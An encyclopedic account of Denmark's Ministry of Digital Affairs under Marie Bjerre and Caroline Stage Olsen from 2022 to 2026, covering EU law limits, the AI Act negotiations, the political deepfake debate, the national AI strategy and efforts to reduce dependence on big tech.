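# Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs under Marie Bjerre and Caroline Stage Olsen

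## The ministry, its ministers and the limits of its powers

Denmark had a separate ministry for digital policy from 15 December 2022 to 3 June 2026. It was called the Ministry of Digitalisation and Equality until August 2024, when it became the Ministry of Digital Affairs (Digitaliseringsministeriet). The ministry handled policy on artificial intelligence and, from then on, also on social media and the large technology companies. Marie Bjerre, of the centre-right party Venstre, led it until August 2024, apart from a two-week break. Her successor was Caroline Stage Olsen, usually known as Caroline Stage, of the Moderates, a centrist party founded by former prime minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen.

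Most of the law in this field is EU law, which limited what the two ministers could decide on their own. Much of their work was negotiating in Brussels and explaining to the Folketing, the Danish parliament, what Denmark could not do by itself. A plan to set an age limit of 15 for social media outlived the ministry. The successor ministry, Forsknings-, Uddannelses- og Digitaliseringsministeriet, gave 1 July 2027 as the expected starting date in its September 2026 press release *Nu kommer aldersgrænse*, but the European Commission has held up the plan.

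### A ministry made from parts of others

A coalition of the Social Democrats, Venstre and the Moderates took office in December 2022 under the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen. Danish prime ministers can create, merge and abolish ministries by royal resolution, without a vote in the Folketing, and Frederiksen used this power to create the new ministry on the government's first day. A notice from the Prime Minister's Office (Statsministeriet), *Bekendtgørelse om ændring i forretningernes fordeling mellem ministrene* (2023), lists what the new ministry took over from others. Digitalisation and IT, including Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the agency for digital government, came from the Finance Ministry. Programmes to digitalise companies and the EU work on data and digitalisation in business came from the Business Ministry. Statistics Denmark came from the Ministry of the Interior and Housing,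 and the department for gender equality, which had no obvious link to the rest, came from the Transport Ministry.

Trade unions and business organisations had lobbied for years for a ministry of digital affairs. One of them, Finansforbundet, the union for employees in the financial sector, interviewed Bjerre as she was moving in. In the resulting article, *New minister for digitalisation calls for more focus on the regulation* (2023), she described the pressure as "intense". She said the government created the ministry because digitalisation had been treated as a technical matter, or a way to save money, inside the Finance Ministry and needed attention of its own. She also expected more regulation from the EU and wanted Denmark to have a strong voice in it.

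### The ministers

Bjerre was a 36-year-old lawyer. She had practised in Aarhus and Aalborg and taken a master's degree in international law in the United States before she entered the Folketing in 2019. She told the union's interviewer that when her party leader rang late one evening to offer her the post, she had to ask him what a minister for digitalisation was.

Bjerre's first term ended on 23 November 2023, when Venstre changed several of its ministers after its leader, Jakob Ellemann-Jensen, resigned. She left the government, and Mia Wagner took her post. DKNYT's *Venstre skifter ud på flere ministerposter* described Wagner as an entrepreneur, and Dunya News' *Denmark gets three new ministers in government reshuffle* described her as an investor. Wagner fell ill and stepped down after a fortnight. Bjerre returned on 7 December, the same week that EU negotiators reached political agreement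 on the AI Act.

Frederiksen made the larger change on 29 August 2024, when she expanded the government to 25 ministers, the most in 30 years according to ABC News' *Denmark has a record 25 government ministers after a major reshuffle*. Bjerre became minister for Europe ahead of Denmark's EU presidency in the second half of 2025, and Stage took over digital affairs.

Stage had spent most of her career in lobbying. Her official biography, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister for Digital Affairs*, lists a business degree from Copenhagen Business School, followed by government affairs posts at British American Tobacco from December 2016 to February 2023. She was eventually responsible for Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands, and from October 2020 she also chaired the Danish tobacco manufacturers' association. She left the industry to become head of politics at the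 Moderates, and in July 2024 she joined the Foreign Ministry as special adviser to Løkke Rasmussen. The Local's *Denmark reveals identity of ministers in new specially-created posts* described her as his spin doctor.

Stage's tobacco job had drawn criticism well before she became a minister. She sat on Copenhagen's city council for Venstre from 2014 to 2020 and was the party's health spokesperson there while working for British American Tobacco. The Copenhagen Post's *Venstre politician slammed over possible conflict of interest* reported that a communications adviser called the combination "a bizarre satire". Stage answered that she had never hidden her employer and had herself asked the city's health and care administration for a ruling. The administration found a conflict of interest and excluded her from discussions of tobacco. The controversy around her appointment in 2024 concerned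 the Moderates, by then her party. Current and former employees of the party alleged a culture of bullying, and The Copenhagen Post's *New minister at the centre of allegations of poor working environment* reported that the complaints also implicated Stage, who had held a leading post there until that summer.

Danish ministers do not have to be members of the Folketing, and Stage was not one until the election of March 2026, when she won a seat with 3,751 personal votes in East Jutland, according to B.T.'s *Tidligere minister for Moderaterne bliver forsvarsordfører* (2026). By then she was on maternity leave. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The minister* names Christina Egelund, a fellow Moderate and the minister for higher education and science, as acting digital minister from 20 January 2026. Stage kept the title until June, but Egelund ran the ministry for its last four and a half months.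 Stage returned from leave in November 2026 as her party's spokesperson on defence and culture.

### Three EU laws and the ministers responsible for them

Nearly everything Bjerre and Stage proposed touches one of three EU laws, and until August 2024 these belonged to three different ministers.

The digital minister was responsible for the AI Act, and Bjerre's ministry negotiated it for Denmark. The act regulates artificial intelligence according to how risky each use is. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. AI systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment or awarding benefits, are classed as high-risk and must meet requirements on data, testing and human oversight. Lighter duties apply to chatbots and AI-generated images, mostly to tell people what they are dealing with. Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, such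 as GPT-4, which can serve many uses and on which other companies build products.

The business minister was responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and other services that carry or store what their users post. It sets out what platforms must do about illegal content, while other EU rules and national law define what is illegal. A platform is not liable for a user's post unless it knows that the post is illegal and fails to act promptly. Platforms open to children must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and the very largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The European Commission, not a national authority, is the main enforcer for these largest platforms.

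The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground, such as consent, for any processing of personal data. Where an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must agree if the child is below the age of data consent. The GDPR sets this age at 16, but each country may lower it to as young as 13. The justice minister was responsible for data protection law throughout. In March 2024 Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet (2024), as the ministry then called itself, asked the Folketing's Finance Committee to move DKK 2.5 million to the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, under section 11 of the state budget, which is the Justice Ministry's. The same request included DKK 14.2 million for an agency of the Business Ministry. Many of the agencies that would carry out the digital minister's national strategy belonged to other ministers.

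Bjerre also did not control the government's expert group on large technology companies, known as the tech expert group. Its secretariat was in the Business Ministry, and the government had appointed it in June 2022, half a year before the Ministry of Digital Affairs existed. Mikkel Flyverbom, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, was its chair. The group wrote three reports, on the companies' business models, their development and use of AI, and their role as digital infrastructure.

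In the August 2024 reshuffle, the ministry lost responsibility for gender equality and cybersecurity and gained responsibility for regulating technology companies (Statsministeriet, *Bekendtgørelse om ændring i forretningernes fordeling mellem ministrene*, 2024).

| Matter | Minister until 29 August 2024 | Minister from 29 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Digital | Digital |
| DSA, including Danish supervision | Business | Digital |
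| Secretariat of the tech expert group | Business | Digital |
| Social media and gaming | Culture | Digital |
| Task force on AI in the public sector | Finance | Digital |
| Telecommunications | Climate and energy | Digital |
| National cybersecurity strategy | Digital | Resilience and preparedness |
| Digital Markets Act, on competition between platforms | Business | Business |
| Data protection law | Justice | Justice |
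| Copyright, including the deepfake bill | Culture | Culture |

Stage was therefore in a much stronger position than Bjerre. She could speak for Denmark on the DSA, and her ministry's area also included the Danish DSA supervisor, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, as Stage (2024) told the Folketing's digital committee. But the Finance Ministry kept the state's own IT operations, according to Digitaliseringsministeriet (2024). And when the government decided to act against deepfakes (realistic images, videos or recordings of a person, made or altered with AI), it chose to do so through copyright law, so the culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, was responsible for the bill.

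### Why Denmark can do little alone

The reorganisation did not change the more important limit on the ministry's powers. The large social media companies have their European headquarters outside Denmark, several of them in Ireland, and two rules of EU law restrict what Denmark can demand of them. The ministry gave the fullest Danish explanation in its *Redegørelse til Folketingets Udvalg for Digitalisering og It*, an account it sent to the Folketing's digital committee in May 2025.

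The older rule is the country-of-origin principle in the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which an online service follows the rules of the member state where it is based. Danish authorities can generally enforce a Danish requirement against a platform based in Ireland only if the requirement is no stricter than the Irish one. An exception allows measures against a particular service if they are necessary to protect, for instance, public health, and are proportionate to that aim. To use it, Denmark must first ask the Irish authorities to act. If they do nothing, or too little, Denmark must notify them and the Commission before enforcing its own rule. The ministry called this process heavy and slow, with some reason, since the ministry would have to repeat it for each service.

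The other rule is that the DSA fully harmonises the law in the field it covers. Member states may neither introduce nor keep national rules in that field unless the DSA expressly lets them, as it does for penalties. A stricter Danish rule on the same subject is therefore unlawful even if Ireland does not object. Stage asked the Commission whether there was any exemption for the largest technology companies, and in February 2025 she told the Folketing that the Commission had said there was none.

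Denmark's attempt to legislate on age verification shows how EU law limits the ministry's powers. In 2023 the government began work on a bill on age verification, a technical check that a user is old enough for a service, rather than relying on the age the user states. The European Commission then told France and Germany that their bills on the subject conflicted with EU law and were invalid. Denmark shelved its bill before it reached the Folketing and began to press for an EU-wide requirement instead.

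The digital committee thought Denmark might still be able to protect children from foreign platforms. In December 2024 it had asked the ministry to examine all the possibilities, and it pointed to the public health exception and to *Dynamic Medien*, a case in which the EU Court of Justice accepted a German ban on selling videos, including foreign ones, by mail order without an age classification. The ministry replied that the case concerned goods, to which the country-of-origin principle for online services does not apply, and that an adviser to the court had since argued for reading the exceptions narrowly.

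The ministry's answer on *Dynamic Medien* is hard to fault. Its case on the DSA is somewhat less secure, because it relies on the Commission's opinion, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the DSA leaves to member states. The Commission's opinion still matters a great deal in practice, because member states must submit draft rules for online services to the Commission before adopting them.

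Denmark keeps some powers. Its authorities can order a foreign platform to remove a specific piece of content that is illegal under Danish law, even if the content is legal in the platform's home country, and they need not notify anyone first. The order should cover only users in Denmark. The Danish DSA supervisor can also collect evidence for others to use. When fake advertisements featuring Danish television hosts appeared on Facebook and Instagram, the supervisor discussed them with the broadcasters DR and TV 2 and sent the case to the Commission and the Irish supervisor. Denmark can also set its own rules where EU law offers a choice, as it did when it raised the age of data consent from 13 to 15.

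### The merger of June 2026

After the election of March 2026, Venstre left the government, and Frederiksen formed a new one with the Moderates, the Socialist People's Party and the Social Liberals. The resolution of 3 June 2026 abolished the Ministry of Digital Affairs and transferred all its tasks to the ministry for research and higher education (Statsministeriet, 2026). The enlarged ministry took the English name Ministry of Science, Higher Education and Digital Affairs. Egelund headed it, and Stage received no post in the new government.

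At the handover ceremony, Caroline Stage Olsen said it was the wrong decision to make digitalisation "a hyphen in another ministry", according to Tidende.dk's *Afgående M-minister kritiserer sammenlægning af ministerier*. She said her time as minister had taught her that digitalisation "is not a niche area" and that Denmark's future depended on it. Bjerre had made much the same argument three years earlier, telling the financial union that a government without a digital minister would one day be as hard to imagine as one without a climate minister.

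It is debatable whether the merger was a demotion for digital policy, which lost its dedicated minister but gained one with more influence. Rune Stubager, a political scientist at Aarhus University, pointed out in Omnibus' *New government* that Egelund had gained a seat on the government's coordination committee and risen to seventh in the ministerial order of precedence, unusually high for a research minister. Egelund rejected Stage's criticism in Computerworld's *Caroline Stage kritiserer ministeriesammenlægning* (2026), arguing that the two fields overlap both politically and professionally. She cited artificial intelligence, which belongs to research as much as to digitalisation and which students in higher education already use every day.

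## Marie Bjerre on AI, December 2022 to August 2024

Bjerre had been a minister for less than five months when the Folketing's digital committee summoned her to a samråd, a hearing at which a minister answers a committee's questions, on 3 May 2023. The committee wanted to know what the government planned to do about AI now that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was on the market. According to the speaking notes Digitaliseringsministeriet sent to the committee, Bjerre wanted an approach that stood "on two legs". Denmark should invest in AI and support innovation, and it should have firm rules to protect citizens, companies and Danish values.

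Bjerre was enthusiastic about AI. In 2021, 24% of Danish companies used it, the highest share in the EU, and she did not want politicians to hinder its spread. Hospitals were using it to analyse breast scans, which reduced specialists' workload and could speed up diagnosis, and she said it would be unethical not to take advantage of that. She compared chatbots to calculators and internet search engines, which had brought growth and jobs. She expected people to discuss locally how to use chatbots.

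But she was also "very worried" about whether companies such as OpenAI protected personal data well enough. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned ChatGPT in March because it suspected OpenAI of handling Italians' data unlawfully and because the service had no age verification. Italians had regained access by the time of the hearing. Bjerre proposed nothing similar for Denmark. She noted that Datatilsynet, which had joined a European task force on ChatGPT, was responsible for supervision. She said employers were primarily responsible if their employees typed business secrets into a chatbot, though the state would help with guidance.

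### Why she planned no Danish AI law

Two of Bjerre's statements from the first half of 2023 seem to contradict each other. CPH Post's *2023: A Wait Odyssey* (2023) reports that she said at a meeting with AI experts, "I have no plans to introduce new legislation for artificial intelligence." But on 12 June, in a written answer to a member of the Danish People's Party, she told the Folketing that AI needed regulation (Digitaliseringsministeriet, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Peter Kofod (DF) stillet den 15. maj 2023*, 2023).

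The first statement was about Danish law and the second mainly about EU law. At the consultation in May she had addressed both, saying that she had no plans for new AI legislation until the EU had finished negotiating the AI Act, and that finishing it was her first priority. Her reasons, given in the June answer, were that Denmark could not deal effectively with the basic problems of AI alone, while common rules would give companies the same conditions across the EU and might set a global standard. Even at the meeting with experts she called rules "essential", as long as they fitted the EU's. Her remark there that existing rules "should be sufficient" is consistent with the rest only if she meant until the AI Act arrived.

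Her argument is strong for developers such as OpenAI, which a small country can hardly regulate alone. It is weaker for Danish employers and public authorities that use AI, since Denmark can easily regulate them. Even for these users, a law passed in 2023 would soon have needed rewriting to fit the AI Act.

Grit Munk, a senior adviser at the engineers' association IDA, told CPH Post that she did not expect the EU's AI Act to take effect in Denmark before 2025 or 2026. She wanted Denmark to tighten its current laws in the meantime, partly to protect vulnerable children who might mistake a chatbot for a friend. She was right about the timing, as the act's first bans did not apply until February 2025. Bjerre left room for some national measures. Her ministry was preparing guidance on AI for companies and citizens, and she was looking into age verification and the age of data consent.

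### Denmark's position in the AI Act negotiations

On 10 January 2024, a month after the EU reached political agreement on the AI Act, Bjerre explained to the digital committee what Denmark had negotiated for. Her notes, *Digitaliseringsminister og minister for ligestilling Marie Bjerres talepapir* (2024), reproduce the government's full negotiating mandate. The previous Social Democratic government had obtained this mandate from the Folketing's European Affairs Committee in June 2022, with the support of every party except the Red-Green Alliance and the New Right.

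The mandate's main principle was that duties should depend on the level of risk. It called for limiting the high-risk category to uses that could do significant harm that is hard to repair, keeping the cost of compliance in proportion to the benefits, and setting requirements for the quality of the data behind high-risk systems. Bjerre agreed with the European Commission's plan to sort uses of AI into categories and leave the rest unregulated, but she thought the Commission had defined the categories too loosely. A month earlier, in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Mona Juul (KF) stillet den 9. november 2023* (2023), she had told a Conservative member that the act was not too far-reaching in its current form, and that the first draft had not been clear enough.

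She counted two changes as successes. One was a narrower definition of AI. The negotiators tightened the Commission's very broad proposal to clearly exclude ordinary software such as Excel. Otherwise, an employer who ranked job applicants in a spreadsheet might have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

The other change was an extra test of whether a system in one of the act's sensitive fields, such as education, poses a high risk. In Bjerre's example, a system that allocates classrooms is not high-risk merely because a school uses it, but one that grades students or allocates places on courses still is, because its output can affect a student's future.

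On bans, Denmark was more cautious than the European Parliament. The Commission had proposed four:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways
- systems that exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups
- social scoring that puts citizens at a disadvantage
- police use of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places in real time

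Bjerre accepted that bans could be necessary, but only where no milder measure would deal with the risk. Denmark had therefore been reluctant to support the Parliament's calls for more and wider bans.

Facial recognition was a major point of disagreement. Bjerre thought police should generally not use it for live surveillance of public places. She still wanted limited exceptions, with safeguards, so that they could use the most effective technology against serious crime when a threat was imminent. She provisionally considered the final text a reasonable balance.

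This part of the act does not apply in Denmark because of the Danish opt-out from EU justice and home affairs law. Denmark had therefore helped to negotiate exceptions that its own police did not need. People in Denmark also cannot rely on the ban, so any limits on the police must come from elsewhere, mainly Danish law.

### The breast cancer example

The mandate did not mention general-purpose AI models, since the government wrote it about six months before ChatGPT became widely known. The Commission's proposal had not directly covered them either. Whether and how to regulate them became one of the last disputes in the negotiations. Bjerre admitted to the committee that the subject was technical and explained the Danish position with an example.

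A small Danish company adapts a general image-recognition system that another company developed, so that it can detect breast cancer. Hospitals will use the results in decisions that can mean life or death, so the adapted system is high-risk. The Danish company must meet all the requirements for such systems, including giving the authorities technical documentation. But much of what the authorities need to know concerns the original system, such as how its developer tested it. If the developer will not share that information, meeting the requirements is almost impossible for the small company.

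Denmark therefore wanted developers of general-purpose systems and models to document their products and share the information with companies that build on them. According to Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 12. maj 2023* (2023), Denmark had led the effort to include general-purpose AI in the position member states' governments adopted in the Council. In December 2023, shortly before the deal, Bjerre still described documentation and transparency as Denmark's aim in this part of the talks.

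The final agreement has two levels of duties. All general-purpose models must meet transparency requirements, and the most powerful ones, which may pose a "systemic risk" in the EU's internal market, must meet further requirements such as risk monitoring. In January Bjerre said Denmark had worked for both levels. But in an answer to the European Affairs Committee the previous December, Bjerre (2023) wrote only that the government had been "open" to extra duties for the most powerful models.

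The breast cancer example supports only the first level. It shows why a small company needs information from a large one, which is a problem of fairness and practicality in the supply chain. It gives no reason to monitor the most powerful models for wider dangers, and Bjerre says little in her notes about what those dangers might be.

### Enforcement and the AI Office

Bjerre told the committee that even perfect rules would have no effect without effective enforcement. Denmark had wanted national authorities to do most of the enforcement through their existing structures, and the Commission to step in for certain cross-border cases, and it got both. The Commission would set up an AI Office to enforce the rules for general-purpose systems and models, which Bjerre credited "not least" to Danish efforts. That is her own assessment, and it is hard to check because 27 governments took part in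 the negotiations, but the outcome clearly matched Denmark's mandate. Bjerre (2024) later told the Folketing that the office would also advise small and medium-sized companies and help member states cooperate on enforcement.

Denmark took longer to settle its side of enforcement. In early June 2024 Bjerre could not yet say how much money the Danish supervisors would get. Later that month she confirmed that several authorities would share the task, with Digitaliseringsstyrelsen coordinating them and representing Denmark in the EU.

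### Where she wanted more regulation

Bjerre sometimes argued for broader rules. At the May 2023 consultation she mentioned social media as an area the AI Act might not regulate enough, and Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of the Socialist People's Party asked her to elaborate. Bjerre replied in writing that she was very satisfied with the Council's compromise overall but would have liked the EU to go further in some areas. She also wanted stricter EU rules for the technology giants, especially their social platforms.

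She called several of the Parliament's amendments interesting. One would have extended the act's high-risk category to the recommender algorithms that large platforms and search engines use to select what each user sees. Another would have extended it to AI systems meant to influence elections. Bjerre did not endorse either amendment. Her ministry was still analysing whether this was the best way to protect children and democracy. The final act classed systems meant to influence elections as high-risk, but not recommender algorithms.

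Bjerre's demands on the technology giants remained fairly general. In April 2024 she criticised Meta, the owner of Facebook, over fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities, and a Conservative MP asked which changes to EU law she would propose. Her reply, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg (KF) stillet den 12. april 2024* (2024), refers to platforms' existing duties under the DSA to let users report illegal content and to deal with the reports, and contains no new proposal. However, the DSA was still the business minister's responsibility.

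On 29 February 2024 the tech expert group presented 13 recommendations on how large technology companies develop and use AI. Erhvervsministeriet's *Ekspertgruppens AI-anbefalinger* (2024) introduces the recommendations, which covered trustworthy information, children, copyright and market dominance. The group wanted platforms to label AI-generated content and technology companies to document that they did not infringe copyright. It also wanted chatbots to be off by default, free to opt out of and without manipulative design.

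Business minister Morten Bødskov answered for the government in April. Erhvervsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 118 alm. del* (2024) responds to each recommendation, some much more firmly than others. The government would press for a rule that toys with built-in AI meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements and that an independent body certify them before children could use them. It would also push for the Commission to investigate whether the tech giants' cloud services belonged under the Digital Markets Act. On copyright, it mostly promised to raise the recommendations in the relevant EU forums.

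Bødskov said the government would pursue most of the recommendations in the EU, because the companies operate across borders. In Denmark, it would look into making Danish language data available for training AI models, and it would write guidelines on how public authorities should buy and use AI.

### Money for AI in the digital strategy

The government had meanwhile agreed on a national digital strategy with eight other parties, from the Red-Green Alliance to the Danish People's Party. Regeringen's *Aftale om ambitiøs og ansvarlig strategi for Danmarks digitale udvikling* (2024), dated 8 February, set aside DKK 740.1 million for 2024 to 2027, including DKK 61 million for a "strategic effort" on AI. The parties would decide later in the year how to spend the AI funding, possibly on Danish language data and a Danish language model.

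Another DKK 17 million went to a regulatory sandbox, where companies and public authorities that develop AI get practical guidance on the AI Act and the GDPR. Bjerre had suggested this kind of help at the consultation in 2023.

The parties wrote that Denmark should "accelerate" the development and use of AI, but DKK 61 million over four years was a small sum for that purpose. A programme to digitalise the utilities sector got DKK 71.5 million, and teaching schoolchildren about technology got DKK 160 million. The December 2024 AI strategy, under Stage, came out of the talks the parties had promised in the agreement.

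### Deepfakes in the spring of 2024

Deepfakes became a Danish political issue at the end of April 2024. The Danish People's Party released an AI-generated video in which Frederiksen appeared to replace the public holidays of Christmas, Easter and Ascension Day with Eid. The party was mocking the government's unpopular decision to abolish another holiday, Great Prayer Day. The libertarian party Liberal Alliance used AI in a video on the same theme, turning Frederiksen and two other ministers into characters in the style of the film director Wes Anderson.

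Bjerre called the Danish People's Party's video "way over the line", according to The Local's *EXPLAINED* (2024). She thought deepfakes could make misinformation look extremely credible, and that people should ask before making one of someone else. The party's leader, Morten Messerschmidt, defended the video as satire that also taught Danes about the technology. The video ends with him waking from a nightmare. A label in the corner marked it as AI-generated (DK Nyt, 2024).

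Messerschmidt had a good case that the videos would fool nobody. Even the culture minister, Engel-Schmidt, who wanted to use copyright law against such videos, conceded that these two were unlikely to deceive anyone. Christiane Vejlø, a Danish expert on people and technology, objected that a deepfake can make a politician look stupid even when viewers recognise it as fake, and that it uses another person as a "digital hand puppet". Her argument supports Bjerre's demand for consent better than Bjerre's own warning about misinformation does, because a label can prevent deception without giving people control over their likeness.

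The AI Act would not have met that demand. Bjerre explained in Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 23. maj 2024* (2024) that providers must ensure their systems mark AI-generated images, sound and video, and that people who make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Both rules require informing the audience, which the Danish People's Party had already done. Bjerre added that sharing a deepfake could in some circumstances already be a crime under the penal code's provisions on identity misuse.

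Nine parties in the Folketing voluntarily went further than the act. On 3 June, six days before the European Parliament election, they adopted guidelines, Folketinget's *Foreløbig politisk linje for brug af deepfakes i politisk kommunikation og valgkampe* (2024). They promised not to make deepfakes of politicians from other parties without consent, and to label every deepfake clearly even when the person had agreed. The guidelines contain no penalties, but if one party thought another had broken the rules, the two would first discuss it in confidence.

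The Danish People's Party and Liberal Alliance refused to join, arguing that the guidelines restricted ordinary political satire, Hofverberg reported for the Law Library of Congress in *Denmark* (2024). The agreement did not bind these two parties, whose videos had started the debate. Kulturministeriet reported that the nine parties that had joined later agreed to amend copyright law to protect against digital imitations.

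Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a research centre inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs, tried to find out how common political deepfakes were in Denmark at the time. It published the results in February 2025 as *AI-kloner og falske valgplakater*. Two consultancies monitored Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok for the centre from 5 May 2024 to election day on 9 June. They collected posts and comments from 2,198 pages of Danish politicians and 484 pages of news media, and searched for other material about the election. They then picked out everything that contained words such as "deepfake", "AI-generated" or "fake".

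This gave 3,517 posts, videos and comments, in which the researchers found only 5 political deepfakes. Two were the April videos by the Danish People's Party and Liberal Alliance, which people were still sharing, and the other three showed foreign politicians. So the researchers found no new deepfake of a Danish politician from the campaign itself.

The researchers also found 14 "cheapfakes", which people make with simpler tools such as photo-editing software. In one, someone changed the slogan on Løkke Rasmussen's election posters from "Change from the centre" to "Change with Islam". Most looked more like satire or ridicule than serious attempts to deceive, though some of those showing Frederiksen were sexually degrading.

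False accusations were more common than fakes. Users accused news media of spreading fake news or deepfakes in 69 cases, and politicians of spreading fake news in at least 20. Climate sceptics, for example, called a genuine campaign video of the politician Villy Søvndal in the Arctic a deepfake. The researchers warned that they could not always tell real suspicion from sarcasm.

A more serious weakness is that the method depends on users describing content as fake, so it would probably have missed a deepfake good enough to fool everyone. The centre said that the study could not give a full picture of how deepfakes spread. It also believed that far more cheapfakes were circulating than the 14 it had found, because the search terms were designed for deepfakes.

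## Caroline Stage Olsen on AI rules and dependence on big tech, August 2024 to June 2026

The AI Act had been in force for four weeks when Stage took office. Bjerre had helped negotiate it, and Stage had to put it into effect in Denmark. Within a year she was asking the EU to simplify it. She also took over from the business minister the question of what to do about Denmark's dependence on a few American technology companies.

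### The December 2024 AI strategy

The February 2024 agreement on digital strategy had set aside money for AI, and in December Stage's ministry published the plan for spending it. Bjerre had said AI policy should combine investment with firm rules. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (2024) also covers both, but emphasizes using more AI. In the foreword, which it signed collectively, the government argues that Denmark should worry more about doing too little than about doing a little too much.

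The strategy has four initiatives, which together cost DKK 133.1 million.

| Initiative | Purpose | Funding, DKK million |
|---|---|---|
| Digital taskforce for AI | Spread AI through the public sector | 30.6 |
| Centre for AI in society | Research, and advice to authorities and companies | 50.7 |
| Platform for Danish language models | Develop small, specialised models that anyone can use free of charge | 30.7 |
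| Danish text data | Release Danish texts for training AI | 21.1 |

This was a small addition to existing plans. The ministry had counted more than DKK 1 billion already set aside for projects involving AI across 18 ministers' areas.

The government ran the taskforce with KL, the association of Danish municipalities, and Danske Regioner, which represents the regions that run the hospitals. The taskforce's first job was to set targets, including how much work, measured in full-time posts, AI could free up by 2030. It could also propose changing laws that stood in the way. One of the strategy's examples is breast cancer screening, where some hospitals let AI replace one of the two specialists who assess each scan. The government and the two associations also agreed that politicians should decide how to use the savings, so a hospital could not count on keeping the time it gained.

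The argument for Danish language models is partly cultural. American companies develop most large models and train them mainly on English text, so the models may reinforce American values and work less well in Danish. The government wanted smaller models for limited tasks, such as answering patients' questions, rather than models that would compete with the large ones. It gave the work to a collaboration between three universities and the Alexandra Institute, a research and technology organisation.

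The text data would come first from the National Archives, the Royal Library and the Folketing. Foreign companies may use it too. This could make American models better at Danish, which would help Danish users but also give them less reason to choose a Danish alternative.

The strategy reports that 28% of Danish companies used AI in 2024, up from 15% in 2023. Bjerre had put the figure for 2021 at 24%, so if the surveys are comparable, much of the rise was a recovery from an earlier fall. To show public support, the strategy cites a February 2024 survey in which 61% expected AI to benefit Danish society over the next 20 years, but only 45% expected it to benefit employees. The ministry and its partner sent the questionnaire to more than 25,000 people and received about 1,500 answers, so people interested in AI may be overrepresented.

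### Danish supervision of the AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in Denmark, but each member state must appoint its own supervisors. Stage introduced a bill to do so on 26 February 2025. In her written presentation, *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2025), she said its purpose was to create a framework for supervising the AI practices that the act bans. The resulting law, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), is dated 14 May and took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Act's bans had applied since February, but its rules on penalties started only in August.

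The law divides the work between three authorities:

- Digitaliseringsstyrelsen supervises the bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, indiscriminate collection of facial images for recognition databases, and reading people's emotions at work or in education.
- Datatilsynet supervises the bans on predicting crime purely by profiling people and on using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions.
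- Domstolsstyrelsen, the courts' administrative agency, supervises the courts' use of AI in their administrative work. The courts themselves decide on AI in judicial work, and their decisions can be appealed.

The law leaves out the ban on live facial recognition by the police, which does not apply in Denmark because of the country's opt-out. To enforce the other bans, the supervisors may enter business premises without a court order, examine an AI system there and temporarily stop its sale if it could pose a risk. Anyone who breaks a ban can be fined.

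High-risk systems needed a broader law, so Stage sent a draft out for consultation on 16 September 2025. She told the digital committee in *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag* (2025) that it would replace the May act and add rules on high-risk systems and transparency. In KL's *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), the municipalities warned that several supervisors could create confusion and asked for a clear and unified structure. Their concern was reasonable, since a municipality that buys a single AI system may have to deal with both Digitaliseringsstyrelsen and Datatilsynet.

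The government's legislative programme scheduled the bill for the second half of February 2026, the month Frederiksen called the election. The narrower 2025 act was still in force in mid-July. The delay matters less because the EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements.

### Admitting the dependence on big tech

The tech expert group presented its report on the technology companies as digital infrastructure in December 2024. A member of the group summarised the report's seven principles in DataEthics.eu's *The Concrete Advice We Gave The Government on Big Tech* and spelled out advice that the report had only implied.

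One principle is that the public sector should not depend on the tech giants' services. Authorities should take the lead in choosing alternatives, including for cloud services and AI, and give weight to data protection, open source and systems that work together. Another is that educational institutions should be free of commercial tech giants, so children do not grow up knowing only Google or Microsoft. For both, the group suggested starting with trials in three municipalities, with financial and professional support. The member thought the municipalities needed an order from above as well as the money, because experience showed KL would not start such trials on its own.

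Denmark has 98 municipalities, so the proposed trials were small compared with the aims. But they would have tested, as a report cannot, whether a whole school or town hall could manage without the usual products.

Stage said at the press conference that the first step, acknowledging the dependence, had now been taken, but that ending it would take time. She wanted to build alternatives and put digital competitiveness on the agenda of Denmark's EU presidency.

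The state's spending supports her caution. In an answer to the digital committee, finance minister Nicolai Wammen put the state's 2025 costs for Microsoft licences and specialist systems at DKK 401.3 million for software and DKK 85.3 million for cloud services. The figures for 2027 are only about 4% lower.

In June 2025 Stage sent the committee a new digital strategy for the whole public sector, covering 2026 to 2029. One of the four focus areas listed in her covering letter is cooperation on "digital sovereignty", meaning greater control over the technology a country relies on. One result was PA Consulting's *Cases på digital suverænitet* (2026), a catalogue of 15 cases from other organisations. They include the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which is replacing Microsoft products with open-source software, and Aarhus, which moved cloud infrastructure from Microsoft to a European supplier.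 The catalogue does not include the ministry's own attempt to use less Microsoft software.

### The ministry's Microsoft experiment

That attempt, which began on 19 June 2025, involved 38 volunteers, according to TechSpot's *Denmark gives up on replacing Microsoft Office, for now* (2026). They wrote documents in Collabora, an open-source office suite, inside the ministry's case-handling system. Their computers still ran Windows. Early news reports said the whole ministry would abandon Microsoft Office by the end of 2025, and the project became mistakenly known abroad as Denmark's departure from Microsoft.

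Stage called the test a first step and did not promise a quick break with the tech giants. "It is not about isolation or digital nationalism," she said, according to Windows Central's *Denmark will stick with Windows*. The ministry would extend the test to the rest of the department only if it went well.

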